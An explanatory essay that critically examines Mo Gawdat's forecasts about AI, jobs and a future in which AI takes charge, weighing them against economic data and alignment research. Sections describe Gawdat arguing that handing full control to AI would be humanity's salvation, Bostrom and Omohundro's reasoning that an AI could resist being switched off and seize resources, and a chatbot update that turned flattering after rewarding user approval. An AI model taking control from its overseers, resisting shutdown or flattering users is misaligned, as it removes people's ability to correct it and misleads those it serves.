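The challenge proves little, because people are bad at predicting what new jobs will appear. *New Frontiers* (2024), by the economist David Autor and colleagues, estimated that about 60 per cent of Americans in 2018 worked in kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

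But the coal example doesn't prove Bartlett right either. Cheaper steam power increased demand for coal, and cheaper AI may well increase demand for computing, but it increases demand for workers only if the extra programs still need people. Gawdat argues that earlier machines replaced muscles, so people moved into work that used their brains, and that AI now replaces brains too. The disagreement therefore depends on whether people keep doing some valuable part of most work.

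Gawdat also said that friends of his, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, had told him that Americans who lost their jobs would become entrepreneurs. He asked whether they really expected this of a truck driver, or of a single mother with three jobs. His point holds even if plenty of new jobs appear, because many people may be unable to do them or to move to where they are.

### What has happened to jobs so far

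The best evidence for Gawdat concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. After generative AI came into wide use in late 2022, their employment fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did much better, which fits Gawdat's view that the most skilled people will keep their jobs for longer. The researchers allowed for shocks that affect a whole company, but technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, which may explain part of the fall.

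The labour market as a whole changed much less. In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab measured how quickly Americans had moved between occupations in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. The mix of jobs was changing slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, but the change had begun before ChatGPT, and they found no discernible disruption. This is consistent with the Stanford result, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce.

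Both studies came out before the much more capable agents of 2026. The later figures are mixed:

- **Productivity:** Output per hour in American businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is at the low end of its range over the past two years. If companies were replacing workers with AI on a large scale, it should be rising much faster.
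- **Demand:** *Axios* reported in November 2026 that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the same quarter, helped by consumer spending. The collapse in demand that Gawdat expects has not begun.
- **Labour's share:** Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of national income in that quarter, *International Business Times* reported in December. This could make 2026 the first year below half since records began in 1929. It is the direction Gawdat predicted, but the share was already falling long before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause.
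- **Software:** The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of software by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September. Writing code is only part of what a software company does, which is a reason to doubt that two engineers with AI can replace 350 people.

AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, and owners are receiving a larger share of income. Mass unemployment, shrinking demand and a universal basic income that the rich later cut are still forecasts.

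### "Only these 5 jobs" and "30% of jobs"

The podcast's titles and descriptions are bolder than the interviews. One version of the 2025 title said that "only these 5 jobs" would remain. Gawdat named musicians, authors, artists, entertainers and comedians as five roles that would. But he also said plumbers had another five to ten years, and expected work based on human connection to survive, along with the best people in other fields. He was not confident about the five either. Earlier in the interview he said that he wouldn't be able to keep writing books smarter than AI's for many more years, and that AI would replace podcasters.

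The gap is larger for the 2026 episode. The Diary Of A CEO advertised it with the claim that "30% of jobs will disappear by 2027", but the automated summary gives 30 per cent in certain sectors, such as call centres and graphic design, by 2028. The title, "You Only Have 3 Years Left", suggests 2029.

These are very different forecasts. The United States has about 160 million jobs, so 30 per cent would be 48 million. It has fewer than 3 million customer service representatives and roughly 250,000 graphic designers, and 30 per cent of those would be under a million. The summary makes other mistakes, but its version is probably closer to what Gawdat said, because in 2025 he also spoke of losses of 10 to 50 per cent in particular sectors.

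His latest statement is more cautious about the present. At a conference in Barcelona in September 2026, he repeated that the world would be unrecognisable by the end of 2027, this time because of teams of 20 or even 1,000 AI agents that work on a problem for days or weeks. But he said jobs were not disappearing the way headlines claimed, Βλαχάκης reported. He said AI had so far mainly replaced call-centre workers, and several companies that tried this had lost money and customers and brought people back. Gawdat thinks the public is about a year behind what insiders see. Even so, for 30 per cent of all jobs to disappear by the end of 2027, nearly all the losses would have to come within 15 months of that speech.

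## Why does he think AI in charge would bring a utopia, and is the argument sound?

Gawdat expects the dystopia to end when people stop making the important decisions. In the 2025 episode of The Diary of a CEO, he said that handing control fully to AI would be "our salvation", because he considers human stupidity a bigger danger than machine intelligence. Advanced AI could plausibly make goods very cheap, but it is less clear why an AI under no human control would share them.

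### Free iPhones and optional work

In Gawdat's utopia, robots make everything and energy costs almost nothing, so goods are free. He compared this to hunter-gatherers finding berries, and said that in 10 or 12 years people could forage for an iPhone, which "nanophysics" would make out of thin air. Work would be optional, and people would spend their time with family and friends, or on hobbies such as restoring classic cars. When Bartlett said that he enjoys building his business, Gawdat told him to carry on. He thinks most people would happily stop working. He said that early humans hunted once a week and had plenty of time to talk and look at the stars, and Bartlett replied that they also killed each other a lot.

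Gawdat called this society "communism that functions", though he added that he is a capitalist and wasn't endorsing either system. He thinks communism failed because it didn't provide what people needed, and that machines could now provide it. But communist governments also failed because nobody could remove the small group that held power, and cheap goods don't solve that problem.

His economics is shaky too. He said that if people keep consuming more, the price of everything will fall to zero. Higher demand normally raises prices, while cheaper production and competition between producers lower them. Even cheap energy requires physical inputs, such as land, metal and glass for solar panels. Many manufactured goods could eventually become almost free, but for that to happen by 2037, people would have to build mines, factories and power lines extraordinarily fast.

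Gawdat also said that "literally every human" would have anything they asked for, but his other statements imply that AI would decide which requests to grant. He told Bartlett that AI definitely wouldn't let him fly back and forth between London and California, and in 2023 he said it might restrict people's lifestyles to protect other species.

Some of what he wants doesn't require AI. He put world military spending in 2024 at up to $2.71 trillion, and said that 10 to 12 per cent of it could end extreme poverty and less than 4 per cent could end hunger. Even if the true costs are several times higher, governments could already afford to do much more than they do, so greater wealth won't necessarily lead them to act.

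### What would stay scarce

Robots could build a million identical villas, but they couldn't put them all on the same beach. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called things like a place on that beach positional goods, because their value depends on other people not having them.

Status is another example. Gawdat proposes persuading the very rich to give up power by offering them as many cars and yachts as they like, since these would cost nothing to make. But yachts wouldn't impress anyone if they were free. Gawdat made a similar point when he said that people wouldn't care about Ferraris if everyone had one.

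Powerful people could also compete for control of the machines, which Gawdat expects AI companies to own. Anyone who can switch off the robots can attach conditions to the free goods, and this power would grow as people came to depend on those goods.

### CERN and the hammer

Gawdat would prefer people to create the utopia themselves, without waiting for AI to take over. He describes a range from mutually assured destruction, where rivals hold back because a war would ruin them all, to "mutually assured prosperity", where they work together because everyone gains. His model for prosperity is CERN, and he wants an equivalent for AI. He suggests that Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia could host scientists from around the world.

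But countries can share CERN's results easily because a new particle gives nobody a weapon or a market. Advanced AI could provide both, so each country would have a reason not to share its best work. Nuclear treaties, which rely on inspectors and satellites, are a closer comparison. An AI treaty could use similar methods to count large data centres, but it is much harder to check what the computers inside are doing. Gawdat also didn't say who would control the finished system. A council of member states governs CERN, and a Gulf monarchy might not accept the same arrangement for the most powerful AI in the world.

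His proposal for regulation is more modest. He compared AI to a hammer: no law can make toolmakers produce one that is useless as a weapon, but governments can punish anyone who uses it to kill. Gizmodo also quoted this comparison and reported his conclusion that governments should regulate the use of AI, not AI itself.

This works well for fraud, where there is a person to prosecute, but badly when the harm is too great to wait for a trial or when an AI agent does something nobody asked for. Governments regulate the design of aircraft and medicines because punishing someone after a disaster isn't enough. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Comparing AI to a hammer also conflicts with Gawdat's other views, because a hammer has no aims, while he says AI has free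 will and his utopia depends on what it will want.

### The second dilemma

Gawdat doubts that leaders will cooperate, so he expects competition to remove them. He calls this the second dilemma: if China hands its weapons over to AI, America has to do the same or lose its advantage. He thinks people will make decisions with AI at first, but will eventually have nothing to add. He saw a small version of this at Google, where engineers added servers wherever the software indicated, without checking, because it had far more information than they did.

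Leaders probably will delegate a great deal to AI, but they could still set its goals. Google's engineers left the placement of servers to software, and people still decided what the servers were for. A president could let AI plan a war and still choose the enemy. Delegation could even make a dictator stronger, because machines would replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

Bartlett raised a version of this problem when he said that the country that tells its AI to dominate and grab resources could end up ruling the world. Gawdat agreed that leaders would give such orders at first, and said this was why he predicts a dystopia. He expects AI to refuse them later. If leaders told it to reduce the population from seven billion to one, he thinks it would eventually decide "that's the wrong objective". He also expects the rival systems to become "one brain", because AI has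 no nationality. Competition could explain why leaders hand decisions to AI, but not why the AI would then replace their goals with better ones.

The handover could also be dangerous in itself. In 2023 Gawdat said a country might start a war just because it knew its enemy had given a machine control of its nuclear weapons. Two years later, he described the same step as part of the path to utopia.

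Governments now say they want humans to keep control of AI. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always control AI, according to his office. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met that month, China said in its account of the talks that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, Voice of America reported, though no written statement from the talks included this. A country could break such a promise in secret, so the pressure Gawdat describes remains. But leaders are aware of it and may be able to resist it.

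### The minimum energy argument

Gawdat trusts AI to behave well because of what he calls the minimum energy principle. His argument in 2025 went like this:

1. Things decay if nobody maintains them, because entropy (roughly, disorder) increases.
2. Intelligence brings order to this chaos.
3. The more intelligent a being is, the less it wastes.
4. Killing people and destroying ecosystems is a waste.
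5. Therefore, a superintelligent AI will not want to do either.

Physicists use the same name for a principle about how systems reach equilibrium, which has nothing to do with intelligence.

The first premise, that things tend to decay, is roughly true, although living things can stay ordered by taking in energy. Gawdat's example was an untended garden that turns into a jungle. But a jungle is full of life, and it counts as decay only by the gardener's standards. An AI with different plans might see a city as decay too.

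**Order:** Intelligence does create order, but order can be good or bad. A well-organised army is very orderly.

Intelligent people often do find less wasteful ways to do a particular task. Gawdat's example was that nobody would spend a million dollars on building a business if they could do it for $200,000. But humans are the most intelligent species, and we also use the most energy and have driven many other species extinct. In 2023 he blamed this on our limited intelligence, saying we are smart enough to build a plane that takes you surfing in Sydney but not smart enough to stop it harming the planet. He may be right that more intelligence would help, but if the benefits only appear above the human level, human history can't be evidence for them.

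The argument fails for killing, because something is a waste only in relation to a goal. Efficiency helps an AI reach its goal but doesn't determine what that goal is. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that we have to judge a technology's costs and benefits by what somebody ultimately values. Mechanical looms made cloth more efficiently, but the weavers they replaced had good reasons to oppose them.

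The general idea, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi. It would see electricity that keeps people warm as wasted, because that electricity could run more computers. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it would calculate fewer digits if they did.

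Omohundro (2008) had already argued in *The basic AI drives* that AI systems with many different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. So an AI could be very efficient and still take everything we need. Even a modest goal might not prevent this. Bostrom imagines an AI that only has to make 32 paperclips, but keeps using more resources to check that it has made 32.

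The orthogonality thesis undermines Gawdat's claim that AI will have our best interests in mind "by definition". It doesn't show that dangerous goals are likely, and Bostrom accepts that people might be able to build a superintelligence that values human welfare.

Bartlett noticed the problem too, and asked whether an efficient AI would want people to stop making demands on health services. Gawdat said this was "definitely true". Bartlett then suggested that it wouldn't want him to have children, because "my kids are going to be an inefficiency". Gawdat replied that this assumes life is an inefficiency. But whether an AI would see life that way depends on its goals, and Gawdat hadn't shown what those would be.

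### Tigers and gazelles

His fuller answer is the fourth inevitable, the claim that it is smarter to create from abundance than from scarcity. In The Singju Post's transcript of the 2023 episode, he imagines a village threatened by a tiger. People would kill the tiger, but "life" would create lots of gazelles on the other side of the village, so the tiger would eat the weak ones and leave the villagers alone. In 2025 he used deer instead of gazelles and added that the tiger's droppings feed the trees whose leaves the deer eat. He concludes that a more intelligent being would find a way to keep the tigers, the rhinos and the humans.

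This is a good argument for looking for solutions that don't involve killing, but the gazelles still die. An ecosystem can flourish while individuals in it suffer, and Gawdat gives no reason to think that AI would treat us like the villagers rather than the gazelles. Extra prey also tends to support more tigers, which might give the village a bigger problem later. Most species that have ever lived are also extinct, so nature doesn't preserve them all.

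### Could a superintelligence discover morality?

A better argument for Gawdat's view is that greater intelligence might bring moral insight. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover these truths much as it discovers mathematical ones, and then act on them. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), argue that reason can show us that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), argue that people who worry about superintelligence use "intelligence" to mean both general intelligence and mere skill at planning. An AI with enough general intelligence to outsmart humanity should also be able to reflect on its goals, which skill at planning doesn't require.

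Bostrom answers that an AI could be superb at planning but still lack the ability to understand moral truths. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this man was irrational, but the man could still be very good at getting what he wants.

Gawdat conceded much of this in 2023. He said that people who don't care about other species tend to be less intelligent, but that when intelligent people don't care, the reason is "their value system". By the same reasoning, an intelligent machine could lack concern for other species because of its values.

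Nobody can rule out that a superintelligence would become moral, but a moral AI wouldn't necessarily give everyone what they ask for. It might conclude, for example, that the interests of billions of farm animals outweigh our wish to eat them.

### "Zero percent"

In 2023, Gawdat said the chance of killer robots chasing people through the streets was "zero percent". He then described two other ways AI might wipe us out for its own reasons. In "unintentional destruction", it removes oxygen from the air because oxygen rusts its circuits, and we die the way insects do when farmers spray their fields. In "pest control", it gets rid of New York's residents to fill the city with data centres. He also put the chance of these at zero, "at least not in the next 50, 60, 100 years".

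He reasoned that people would do the damage first. If someone built killer robots, another person would order them to kill before the robots decided to do it themselves. But this doesn't make the risk from AI zero. The chance of a catastrophe caused by AI itself is the chance that people avoid causing one first, multiplied by the chance that AI then causes one. If those chances were 70 per cent and 10 per cent, for example, the risk from AI itself would be 7 per cent.

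The estimate also conflicts with his own forecast. He expects humanity to survive the dystopia and AI to take charge by about 2042, so AI would be in control for more than 30 of the 50 years after 2023, with no human catastrophe happening first. He was also inconsistent within the 2023 episode, where he said there was "a likelihood that we'll be hiding from the machines".

Several experts give much higher figures:

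- **Geoffrey Hinton** told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years.
- **Evan Hubinger**, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade, while judging current models low-risk, as the Center for AI Safety reported in September 2026.
- **AI researchers** gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, in a survey of 2,778 people by Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

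These are personal judgements, and they may include the risk of people misusing AI, which Gawdat's zero does not. But saying that something can't happen requires much stronger evidence than saying it has a 10 per cent chance, and Gawdat didn't have that evidence.

### Can ordinary users be "good parents"?

Gawdat's main advice in 2023 was for people to behave like good parents to AI. He said the way we chat with AI today will shape its ethics, and that by his calculation it would be enough if 1 per cent of people set a good example, though he didn't explain the calculation. He compared AI to Superman, who became a hero because his adoptive parents taught him to protect people, but would have become a supervillain if they had told him to rob banks.

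This illustrates the orthogonality thesis well, because Superman would have the same powers either way. It also contradicts the minimum energy argument, because if superintelligence is good by definition, it doesn't matter how we raise it.

A language model gets its values in two main stages. First, it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, which contain both kindness and cruelty. Then developers train it to behave in particular ways, using example answers, ratings and written principles. Chatting with a finished model doesn't normally change its weights, so being polite to ChatGPT may improve the rest of your conversation, but it doesn't directly teach the model anything permanent.

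Companies can use the conversations for training later, depending on their policies and the user's settings. By default, OpenAI has trained on ordinary ChatGPT conversations but not on those of business customers. Ordinary users can opt out. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumer users to choose whether theirs could be used. The developers still decide which conversations to use and what the model should learn from them.

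User feedback can also teach a model the wrong behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered people too much. The company said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Rewarding the model for pleasing users didn't make it more ethical, even though those users weren't bad people.

Better evidence supports the idea that AI can learn from good examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories about AI behaving well also helped, as did training on documents explaining the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.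 Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the models' behaviour on the test but not in separate audits.

Gawdat was therefore right that good examples can matter, but the developers chose the examples in this research. Good behaviour may also fail to carry over to new situations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Running a country would be very different from anything in a model's training. Once leaders had handed over control, they might not be able to correct the model's mistakes.
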